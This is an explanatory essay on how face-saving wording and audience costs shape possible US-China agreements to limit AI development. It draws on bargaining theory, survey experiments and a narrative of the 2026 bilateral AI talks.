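# Face-saving arrangements in international agreements on AI development

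## What face-saving means, and what AI negotiators have agreed so far

A face-saving arrangement is any feature of a deal that lets a party comply without looking defeated, whether or not it changes what the party must do. Negotiators use such arrangements in ceasefires, trade disputes and arms control. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, opened official talks on its risks in 2026. Some researchers would like such talks to produce an AI development agreement, a deal between states that limits, slows, sets conditions on or monitors the building of advanced AI systems.

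The usual worry about such an agreement is that each government fears the other will sign and then carry on in secret. The usual answer is verification, the methods by which parties check that others keep an agreement. But even with perfect verification, each government would still have to announce the deal and defend it at home. A government that would appear to have given in may turn down terms it would otherwise have accepted.

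Suppose a deal is worth 10 points more to a government than continuing to race, but it would lose 15 points by looking beaten. It refuses, and both countries go on racing toward an outcome that neither wants. If a different announcement reduces that loss to 4, the government signs, even though the limits on its AI programme may be exactly the same. In general, a government accepts when *m* > *f*, where *m* is what it gains from the deal over racing and *f* is what it loses by being seen to give way. Better wording can reduce *f*, but it can't get a government to sign when *m* is negative, because that government would rather race even if signing didn't make it look beaten.

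### Face, and what saving it involves

Face is the standing that a government or leader claims before an audience and can lose by visibly giving way. The audience might be voters, a ruling party, allies or the rival in the negotiations.

The standard academic account of face comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1955 essay "On Face-Work", which is about ordinary conversation. People present a certain picture of themselves when they deal with others, and face is the good opinion they claim on the basis of that picture. Goffman's main observation was that people help protect each other's face. When someone blunders, the others present often look away, change the subject or accept a thin excuse, because a humiliated person makes the scene worse for everybody. He also described a repair ritual in which someone points out the offence, the offender apologises or explains, the injured person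 accepts this, and the offender shows gratitude. Goffman took part of his vocabulary from writing about Chinese manners, but he thought people in every society do this work, so his account applies to American negotiators as well as Chinese ones.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, applied the idea to states. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he distinguished mere pride from a country's reputation for action, meaning what other governments expect it to do. He thought such a reputation was one of the few things worth fighting over. Like Goffman, he concluded that a government should sometimes help the other side save face. If backing down would do a government too much harm, it should help its adversary back down by separating the adversary's prestige from the dispute. His earlier book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) makes the same point about bargaining.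 A negotiator may need to find a reason why the opponent's concession doesn't count for much, since an opponent who expects a concession to look like a crushing defeat won't make it.

An off-ramp is a course of action that lets a party leave a confrontation without losing more face than it can bear. The term fits a crisis already under way, in which parties have made threats and announced positions. A face-saving arrangement can also be part of a negotiation in which nobody has threatened anything.

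Face-saving gets confused with appeasement and compromise. Suppose Washington asks Beijing to stop training AI models above a certain size. If Washington drops the request to avoid a quarrel, that is appeasement, because it gives up the limit. If the two governments agree on a larger size, that is compromise. If they keep the original size, and Beijing announces it as a Chinese safety rule on the same day that Washington announces an American one, the arrangement saves face without weakening the limit.

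A rough test is to imagine that the deal stays secret. The compromise would still be worth just as much to both sides, but the matching announcements would be worthless. The test doesn't settle every case, because money or market access can be both compensation and face-saving. It has value even in secret, and it also gives a leader something to show at home.

Face-saving also differs from deceiving the other party, where one government wrongly believes that the other has accepted a limit. In a face-saving arrangement, both governments know the terms, and outsiders get a kinder description of them. That description may well mislead outsiders, which is a fair moral objection, but neither government relies on a promise that doesn't exist.

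In 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping made an agreement that was mostly a matter of presentation. Both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each already favoured the policy for its own reasons. Neither could look beaten because neither gave anything up, which is also the weakness of the example.

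### What an agreement could ask a state to give up

A serious limit on AI development would require much more. The most detailed proposal for one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want governments to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

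The draft by Scher and colleagues starts by limiting the scale of training, the process in which a model learns from data. It measures scale by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, Chinese and American companies had already released models trained with four to five times the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A government would therefore have to tell its companies to use less computing than they had used before, and couldn't present the limit as a cap on some distant future technology.

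The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could keep making AI more capable even under a fixed limit on computing power. It prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

Secrecy is another concern, because intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply well beyond the giant data centres, probably to some universities and mid-sized firms.

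Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", risks leaking sensitive information and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse, and they concede that the political will doesn't exist yet. They also think a pause by one country would achieve little, estimating that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

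### What the leader and the follower each fear

The same ceiling can look like a defeat from both capitals, for different reasons.

The leading country would be humiliated by giving up a lead it has boasted about. President Donald Trump has tied his standing to staying ahead. At the September 2026 summit in Washington, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep US leadership, according to a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that at the same summit he refused to slow down and claimed a large lead over China. After such statements, even a limit that bound China equally would need explaining to Americans, since the country in front appears to have more to lose by stopping.

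Signing a document that makes second place permanent would humiliate the country that is behind in AI. The draft lets people go on using existing AI systems, so whichever country has the better models at signing keeps them, and the other loses its means of catching up. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes Beijing's existing complaint that US export controls on advanced chips are an attempt to hold back Chinese development. Safety talks could raise the same suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if Washington used them to press China on its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, China would see this as a backdoor way to restrain its competitiveness.

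Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published two principles that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. These were that the talks should distinguish security threats from technological competition, and that the United States must first prove that any rules work equally well against its own companies. Both demands make sense for a follower, because they would let Beijing accept a restriction as a safety measure that binds everyone rather than as a means of American control.

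The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the demand about American companies is less tough than it sounds because the US government had already mostly met it. The government had used export controls to force two models by the American company Anthropic off the market for weeks, and it ran an unofficial licensing system for advanced models that exempted Chinese open ones. If so, Washington could have offered Beijing a reassuring point while conceding almost nothing. But the licensing system was secret, so it is not much use to a Chinese official who has to show that the Americans are bound too.

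It isn't settled who counts as the follower. Before the Washington summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, which would make the request a sign of weakness.

### The US-China talks of 2026

An earlier attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade and politics. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly.

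Trump visited Xi in Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim more narrowly, as a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

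**Washington, September.** Bessent set low expectations on 8 September, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, citing a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement, reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng then set up the dialogue within their existing trade talks of 20 to 23 September and held its first session. After Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, both governments announced the dialogue, under different names, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American name uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for all AI since that month. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House promised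 another exchange by November.

Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Xi, by contrast, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*.

The outcome makes more sense next to what outsiders had asked for. The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for September:

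- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on slowing frontier development, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on controlling AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control

The governments' announcements include a phone line and a date for more talks, but not for talks about slowing down AI development. Neither side loses face by agreeing to a phone line. The announcements don't include a shared definition of a security threat, which is unsurprising because such a definition could later oblige one side to stop something.

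Some specialists think the talks should stay this modest. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to exchange testing methods regularly, with nothing required in return, and would leave red lines until the two sides have built some trust. Such an exchange would almost completely avoid the problem of face because neither side would be seen making a concession, but it would also set no limits. Former Biden administration official Chris McGuire, whose view they reject, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, which would bring back the problem of face.

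On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese government's published account of the meeting pledged greater cooperation on AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

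The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

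So the two countries have not agreed to any binding limit on AI development. Nothing they have announced requires either one to train a smaller model, stop a line of research or open a data centre to inspectors. It is hard to tell from outside whether face has much to do with that. Trump may believe that racing is better for the United States, in which case *m* is negative and no arrangement will help. Or he may see some value in a limit but be unwilling to look like the president who gave up the lead. He would probably say the same things in public either way. Bessent's remark about pausing fits a third explanation, ordinary distrust. He gave China's expected refusal as the reason, which at least formally leaves open what Washington would do if China agreed.

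The Chinese Commerce Ministry had said the next round of the AI dialogue would be held by the end of November. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session or counted the Shenzhen summit as that round. The presidents are due to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will attend, according to a Russian news report, AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

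## Why governments pay a price for visibly giving way

The gain *m* that a government weighs against its loss of face depends on two things, and a negotiator can try to change either. One is the value of the deal, *D*, and the other is the value of having no deal, *N*, so *m* is *D* − *N*. With *F* for the face cost, a leader signs if

*D* − *F* ≥ *N*

Suppose a government values a limit on AI training at 10 and continuing the race at 6. If the leader would lose 7 in face by signing, the deal is worth only 3, and the leader refuses. With a loss of 3, the deal is worth 7, and the leader signs. The leader would accept any loss of face up to 4.

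Someone who wants that signature can raise *D* with a side payment, which is something of value given on another issue, or lower *N* by threatening to make life without a deal worse. But threats tend to raise *F* too, because a leader who signs after a public threat looks bullied. Suppose Washington announces that it will tighten chip restrictions unless Beijing accepts the limit, and this lowers Beijing's *N* from 6 to 4. If Beijing's face cost stayed at 3, it would have more reason to sign. But if the announcement raises the face cost to 7, signing is worth only 3 to Beijing, compared with 4 for no deal, so Beijing refuses.

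A boast can do the same damage without any threat. Suppose both governments start with *D* = 10, *N* = 6 and *F* = 3, so both would sign. Then the American president tells a rally that China has caved. The president's face cost falls to 1 because the deal now looks like a victory, but Beijing's rises to 7 and it refuses to sign. Washington gets 6 instead of the 7 it would have had without the boast.

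The president may boast anyway. Washington gets 9 if Beijing still signs, so boasting gives it a better result on average whenever the chance of Beijing signing despite the boast is above one in three. A calculating leader could therefore boast even when doing so will probably kill the deal.

In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2016) measured how much a foreign leader's words alone can change public approval of compromise. They told 2,500 American adults about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. Some read that the Russian leader wanted negotiations with international participation, and others that he had threatened to see Russia's rights "respected on the battlefield". The story then ended in either a peaceful division of the territory or a war that killed about 1,500 troops on each side, and respondents said whether they approved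 of the president's handling of it. The threat lowered approval of settlements that gave the United States less than half the territory, and it raised approval by 18 percentage points for a president who fought and won.

### How public threats trap leaders

The best-known theory of why visibly giving way hurts governments concerns audience costs, the political penalties that leaders face at home or abroad for making a threat or commitment and then backing down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance between two states that want the same prize. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or keep the confrontation going, which the model calls escalation. If either attacks, both states get their expected value from war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed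 down incurs an audience cost that grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

Suppose each leader would lose 12 by going to war, while audience costs, the losses from publicly backing down, grow by 3 a day for leader A and by 2 a day for leader B. On day four, A would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, so from then on A will not back down. B would lose 8 by backing down that day and 12 by fighting, so B gives way. B can work this out in advance, and therefore gives way at the start, before any audience costs have built up. A wins only because its public would be angrier if it backed down, even though A is no stronger than B and doesn't want the prize more.

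In that simple version, each leader knows how much war would hurt the other, but in Fearon's model leaders know only how much it would hurt themselves, so at first neither can tell whether the other is bluffing. They learn by waiting, because leaders who dread war tend to back down early, when doing so does them little harm, and those who remain are more likely to be willing to fight. If both hold out until backing down would be worse for them than fighting, they go to war. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is less likely to back down, and that democracies can signal their intentions more clearly.

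A public that punishes its leader for backing down is therefore an asset, but *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) shows that it can also be a liability. Özyurt keeps Fearon's game but supposes that some leaders are stubborn and will never back down, and that ordinary leaders can imitate them. In equilibrium, ordinary leaders give way at a higher rate when their publics punish them less for it. If a leader with such a public is still holding out after a while, the opponent has good reason to think that the leader is stubborn.

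That reputation can outweigh the other side's angrier public when war would do a lot of damage relative to the value of the prize, or when stubborn leaders are common. If the prize is worth 10 and war would do 40 in damage, the reputation matters more once each side thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the other is stubborn. In a dispute over AI between nuclear powers, war would presumably do far more damage than the prize is worth, unless the leaders believe that superintelligence would settle every other dispute between them.

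No AI negotiation so far closely resembles Fearon's crisis, but public demands can make it harder for a government to back down even when no troops are involved. A president who demands on television every day for a month that China stop a training run has less room to settle than one who raised the issue once in a meeting.

### Does an easy way out spoil a threat?

If threats are believable because of audience costs, face-saving looks harmful. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) illustrates the problem with a simple model. Leader A issues an ultimatum, and leader B either concedes or resists. If B resists, A must fight or back down. B believes the ultimatum only if A would find backing down worse than fighting.

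Suppose government A would lose 10 units by fighting government B and 15 by backing down. A's threat to fight is believable, and B concedes if the prize isn't worth a war. Now suppose everyone expects A to have a face-saving exit that reduces its loss from backing down to 5. B knows that A would take it, so B resists. Similarly, if a government keeps its promises partly because breaking them would be humiliating, a ready-made excuse makes those promises less credible.

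*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) lists many excuses that leaders use for not carrying out a threat. Leaders claim that the opponent's action wasn't the kind they had warned about, that a boycott has already fulfilled the threat, or that they are deferring to neutral opinion. Snyder and Borghard accept that an opponent who foresees the loophole may take the threat less seriously.

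The main reply is that the objection concerns making it easier for the leader who made the threat (A) to back down, whereas many face-saving arrangements make it easier for the other leader (B) to comply. In Tomz's model, these have opposite effects. Making it less humiliating for B to concede makes B more likely to do so and doesn't change A's willingness to fight.

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, presents a model in which both leaders have a domestic audience. A private threat is less believable than a public one because the leader who makes it can drop it quietly, but it also lets the target yield quietly. Kurizaki found that this second effect can make up for the lost credibility, so a private threat can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. He illustrates this with the dispute over Alaska's boundary.

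The objection still holds when an exit protects the party whose threat or promise needs to be believed, when the other side can foresee the exit, and when only the fear of losing face held that party to its word. In an AI development agreement, this is mostly a problem for enforcement. Suppose each government promises to reimpose trade restrictions if the other exceeds the training limit. If the clause is so loose that a government can ignore a violation without embarrassment, its rival will take that into account when deciding whether to cheat. Vagueness about which country first proposed the limit doesn't create this risk, because nobody's compliance depends on it. An exit improvised during a crisis also does little harm the first time, but after several crises everyone will expect one.

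### Experiments on humiliation and threats

Nobody can measure *F* directly, so researchers have looked for evidence of it in laboratory experiments, surveys and the records of old crises. Some of the earliest evidence comes from Bert Brown's 1968 bargaining experiment, which Johnson summarises in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face*. An accomplice of the experimenter systematically exploited all the participants in the same way. An audience then told some of them that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others that they had looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate, and did so more severely, even though retaliating meant giving up some of their winnings.

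Brown's participants were reacting to an injury they had already suffered. Johnson's own experiment, published in *Psychonomic Science* in 1971, tested whether the need to save face also makes people defy a threat. Twenty male students each played a board game against an accomplice, moving chips toward goals worth 3,000, 1,000 or 300 points, and were paid according to their score. After the student's first move toward the largest prize, the accomplice sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went there. Obeying was the sensible choice, because the fine would cancel out the largest prize and the 1,000-point goal was still open.

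A man watched and plotted the moves on a wall map for half the students, and an attractive woman did so for the other half, because earlier work had suggested that young men worried more about how they looked in front of a woman. With the man watching, nine out of ten students obeyed at once and the tenth obeyed after some resistance. With the woman watching, two obeyed at once, four obeyed later and four never obeyed.

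The second group also cared less about avoiding the fine and saw the opponent as less greedy. Johnson interprets this to mean that they felt personally attacked and no longer saw a rival trying to win money. He advised delivering threats in private. Each group had only ten students, and embarrassment in front of a woman is very different from a president's embarrassment in front of a country. Still, the difference in compliance was very large, and the fine was the same for everyone.

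The power to threaten can make agreement harder even when nobody is trying to look good. *The Face of Bargaining* (1961) describes an earlier bargaining game in which players had the most trouble agreeing when both could threaten, somewhat less when only one could, and maximised their payoffs only when neither could.

Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, studied high-profile political and military leaders rather than students, who are a weak stand-in for people who run governments. The leaders came from an executive programme at Harvard's Kennedy School and were compared with a demographically matched group. Participants made decisions for real money in a task, framed as a story about war and peace, that measured how far people keep investing in a failing course. Fear of losing status made them invest more, though having power protected people against the worst of this effect.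 If states behave similarly, a government that feels it is falling behind in the AI race would find it hardest to abandon an expensive programme, even one that was going badly.

A 2021 study by Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them*, came closer to the US-China case. They gave 1,761 people in the United States different stories set in a dispute over American military access to the East and South China Seas. Respondents became much more willing to use force, risk war and accept economic costs and military deaths after reading that a Chinese attack had killed an American pilot. Their resolve didn't rise when the pilot died in bad weather on the same kind of mission, so the death alone can't explain the difference. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang argue that the attack put the country's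 honour and reputation for resolve at stake. They add, based on historical cases, that incidents seem more provocative when they are public, intentional and disrespectful, and when nobody apologises.

### What voters do to leaders who back down

In 2004, Tomz ran a survey experiment on which much later work builds. In it, 1,127 American adults read that one country had invaded another. The president stayed out in one version, and threatened to intervene but then did nothing in the other. The invader won in both. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with 33% of those whose president had stayed out, which gives an audience cost of 16 points.

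Trager and Vavreck's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* added two factors that matter to a negotiator, the wording of the threat and the option of fighting. Their first experiment, with about 10,400 people in 2006, compared a vague threat with a specific one. A president who stayed out from the start had 40% approval. One who said the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion, but then did, had 25%. One who said the US military would protect the smaller country, but then didn't send it, had 16%. The wording of a leader's initial threat can therefore change how much approval they lose by backing down.

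The second experiment, with 2,500 people in 2008, covered every way the crisis could end:

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Threatened, fought and won | 55% |
| Threatened, fought and failed, losing over 4,000 troops | 40% |
| Stayed out from the start | 35% |
| Threatened, then backed down | 24% |

Approval was highest when the threat worked and the invader withdrew. The low approval for backing down is more worrying, because it means a president who has made a specific threat gets higher approval by losing a war than by dropping the threat, at least in a story that respondents read on a screen in a minute or two.

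Leaders seem to expect such penalties. In 2006, Tomz and three students gave British members of Parliament nearly the same story and asked how voters would react. Of the 27 who read about an empty threat, 59% predicted that most voters would disapprove, compared with 15% of the 20 who read that the prime minister had stayed out. The sample is small, but leaders' expectations matter as much to the inequality as voters' actual reactions, because *F* affects the decision through what a leader fears will happen.

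### The sceptics

Audience costs matter much less in real crises than the surveys suggest. Snyder and Borghard reviewed crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. They studied four more closely, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders avoided threats that would limit their options. Publics cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether the leader's actions matched earlier statements, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and also found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

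Political scientists Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu share some of these doubts about the theory but aren't convinced by the historical evidence against it. One problem is that leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down will avoid getting into that position, so historians could find no cases even if the fear were strong. This only partly explains the lack of evidence, though, because diplomatic papers should at least sometimes show an official worrying about such punishment.

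The sceptics' case weakens the argument for face-saving less than it first appears to. Snyder and Borghard define audience costs narrowly, as the penalty for failing to carry out a public threat. They agree that publics care about national honour and reputation for resolve, and say this concern is largely independent of whether the leader has made a threat. That broader concern is part of *F*. An American president could therefore lose face by accepting an AI limit even without having vowed to refuse one, so avoiding ultimatums wouldn't remove the problem.

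If the sceptics are right that voters mostly judge a policy's substance, a leader with a popular policy can contradict old statements without losing much support, and clever wording won't protect a leader whose policy voters hate.

### Is face a specially Chinese concern?

The experiments on humiliation and backing down suggest that Americans care about face, since nearly all the participants were American. Yet American writing on negotiation with China often treats face as a local custom that visitors must learn. Saylor Academy's *Face negotiation theory* summarises the work of the communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey. Like Goffman, she treats face as universal, but she adds that people understand and protect it differently across cultures.

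John Oetzel, Ting-Toomey and colleagues tested this in *Face and Facework in Conflict* (2001), a questionnaire study of 768 people in China, Germany, Japan and the United States. The strongest predictor of how people handled face was whether they saw themselves mainly as independent individuals or as members of a group. Responses also differed by country. People in Germany and the United States, the more individualistic countries, worried more about their own face and were more inclined to dominate a conflict, while people in China and Japan worried more about the other person's face and were more likely to avoid a confrontation. But the questions were about conflicts between individuals, and someone who is tactful with a colleague may still react angrily to a territorial dispute between countries.

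In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe describe two survey experiments with Chinese citizens about China's territorial and maritime disputes. Participants disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, much as Americans did. Yet they approved of bluster, or vague threats that the government never carried out. Americans in Trager and Vavreck's study punished even vague threats that went unfulfilled, though the two studies' scenarios differed too much for a strict comparison.

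If Chinese opinion works this way on AI, Beijing could denounce American attempts to contain China's technology and still sign a limit, as long as it hadn't specifically promised never to. It may be able to drop harsh general language about American motives without much public backlash. Humiliation by foreign powers is also central to China's official history, so a limit that looks foreign-made may be harder to accept than an identical one with a Chinese name.

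### Would voters punish restraint on AI?

Polls suggest that American voters would accept slower AI development, although their leaders often talk as though voters would punish them for it. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, which may have influenced its choice of questions. But in a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to lead in technology, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Most respondents to that survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced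 AI than other countries.

Both majorities could easily include the same people, and an agreement with China would test which wish they held more strongly. The polls measure support for limits, which belongs in *D*. They don't measure what respondents would think of a president who had promised to win the race and then accepted a ceiling alongside China. Someone could support the ceiling and still think the president had been outplayed.

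In Gottfried and Trager's Arctic experiment, approval of the president was 29% when the United States got none of the territory, peaked at 80% when it got exactly half, and fell to 66% when it got more. This suggests that Americans preferred an even split to a larger share. An AI limit that bound both countries equally might benefit from the same preference.

However, according to the theory that Gottfried and Trager rely on, people tend to see an equal division as fair when neither side has done anything to create the thing they are dividing. That is true of the Arctic, but American companies built the models that put the United States ahead, so many Americans may feel that an equal ceiling takes away something their country earned.

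There is less evidence about Chinese public opinion. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The sample was online and the question was about products, so the result implies little about attitudes to limits on training. It does suggest that a Chinese leader would find it harder than an American one to present a slowdown as something people had been asking for.

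### Which audience matters

Donald Trump, the current American president, can't run for the office again, so the simple version of audience-cost theory, in which a leader fears losing the next election, fits him poorly. He may still care about his party's prospects and his own legacy. Being a Republican may also reduce the disapproval he would face for giving way. Among independent voters in Trager and Vavreck's second experiment, 65% disapproved of a Democratic president who stayed out of the conflict, compared with 23% for a Republican. Only 47 independents answered that question, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction matches the old idea that a hawk can make peace more safely than a dove.

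Trump may also lose less by backing down because people expect him to change position. Looking back at his threats to North Korea in 2017 and early 2018, the political scientist Eric Min judged that fears of his tweets committing him to conflict had been overblown, partly because his inconsistent statements had already damaged his credibility. The same reputation would make his signature on an AI agreement less reassuring to Beijing.

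Unlike other audiences, AI companies and their investors would mainly lose money from a training limit, which lowers *D* for a government that cares about their success. They affect *F* only indirectly, by telling everyone else that the president has surrendered to China. That accusation would be harder to make if leading companies said publicly that they could accept the limit.

For Xi Jinping, the people who could do him the most harm are probably senior figures in the Communist Party. The British politicians in Tomz's study were divided on whether an autocrat has less to fear than an elected leader. Asked who would be more likely to lose power after backing down in a military confrontation, 46% chose the democratic leader, 32% chose the dictator and 22% saw no difference. Those who chose the dictator pointed out that he can't share the blame and depends on looking strong. They also noted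 that dictators, unlike prime ministers, often die when they are deposed.

Party elites are harder to manage than the public because censors can keep an awkward clause out of the newspapers but can't hide it from the officials who must carry it out. Someone in the Chinese leadership who opposed a training limit would know how many operations it allowed and which Chinese models exceeded it. A flattering announcement might satisfy the public, but that opponent would still have all the facts he needed to argue against the limit. To persuade him, Xi would need something in the terms themselves, such as an obligation that visibly binds American companies too.

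The other government is also an audience, and it knows the terms better than any other. If Beijing accepts a training limit under pressure, Washington may conclude that pressure works and press China next on its open-source models. Beijing can anticipate this, so its reluctance may have little to do with pride. No announcement can ease that fear, because Washington helps write it and already knows what Beijing conceded. Only a believable promise that the demands will stop there could reassure Beijing.

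## Wording that lets each side describe the deal its own way

Two governments can accept the same obligation and describe it differently, so that each can tell its own public it didn't give way. Neither can hide the terms from the other, since they negotiated them together, but well-chosen wording can improve how everyone else sees the deal.

Negotiators start by settling what each party has to do, preferably in terms that both can check, such as a date, a number or a list of sites. Then they leave open the question they disagree on, which is usually who gave in, what to call something or who has a right to what. Finally, each government publishes its own account and doesn't publicly contradict the other's, though either can still wreck the arrangement at this stage by boasting.

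This works even though anyone can read both accounts, because most people hear about a deal from their own politicians and press. Those who look further find only two versions of events. A critic who wants to prove that a leader surrendered would have a stronger case if the leader's own government had admitted it.

Suppose Washington and Beijing have agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They could issue parallel texts, two documents with the same limit, in which each government presents the ban as its own rule. They could use constructive ambiguity, wording chosen so that each party can read it in its own favour. For example, a joint document could call the limit "consistent with each country's responsibilities", which Beijing could take to mean that the richer country must do more. Or they could give the limit a neutral name, such as "the Geneva threshold", that credits neither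 country.

How risky a wording is depends on whether officials from both countries would, in private, give the same account of what they now have to do. They should if the deal uses parallel texts or a neutral name, but they may not if it uses constructive ambiguity. If they disagree about something important, the two governments don't really have a deal.

### One dialogue with two names

Washington published its list of results from Xi's state visit late on Friday 25 September 2026, and Beijing published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. They match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology and the order of the countries.

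| | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

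In the last row, Washington described the deal in its own way and also made a claim about what Xi had accepted. Trump had announced "super intelligence" as his new name for AI only on 22 September, the day before the visit began, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. After the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded that China "respects their choice of the term", as reported in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This treated the name as an American choice rather than a joint one, without contradicting Trump. Denying his claim would have embarrassed him just after he had hosted Xi, and adopting the name would have looked like taking instructions.

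Trump's reasons for the change were mostly domestic. He told reporters that "artificial" means fake, CBS News reports, and on 29 September he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the older term. But it defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so for now the two governments are talking about the same thing.

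The episode is only modest evidence that wording is powerful, because the governments had no limit to disguise. The new name may even make a serious limit harder to discuss, because in official American usage an agreement to prevent superintelligence, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would now mean an agreement to prevent AI.

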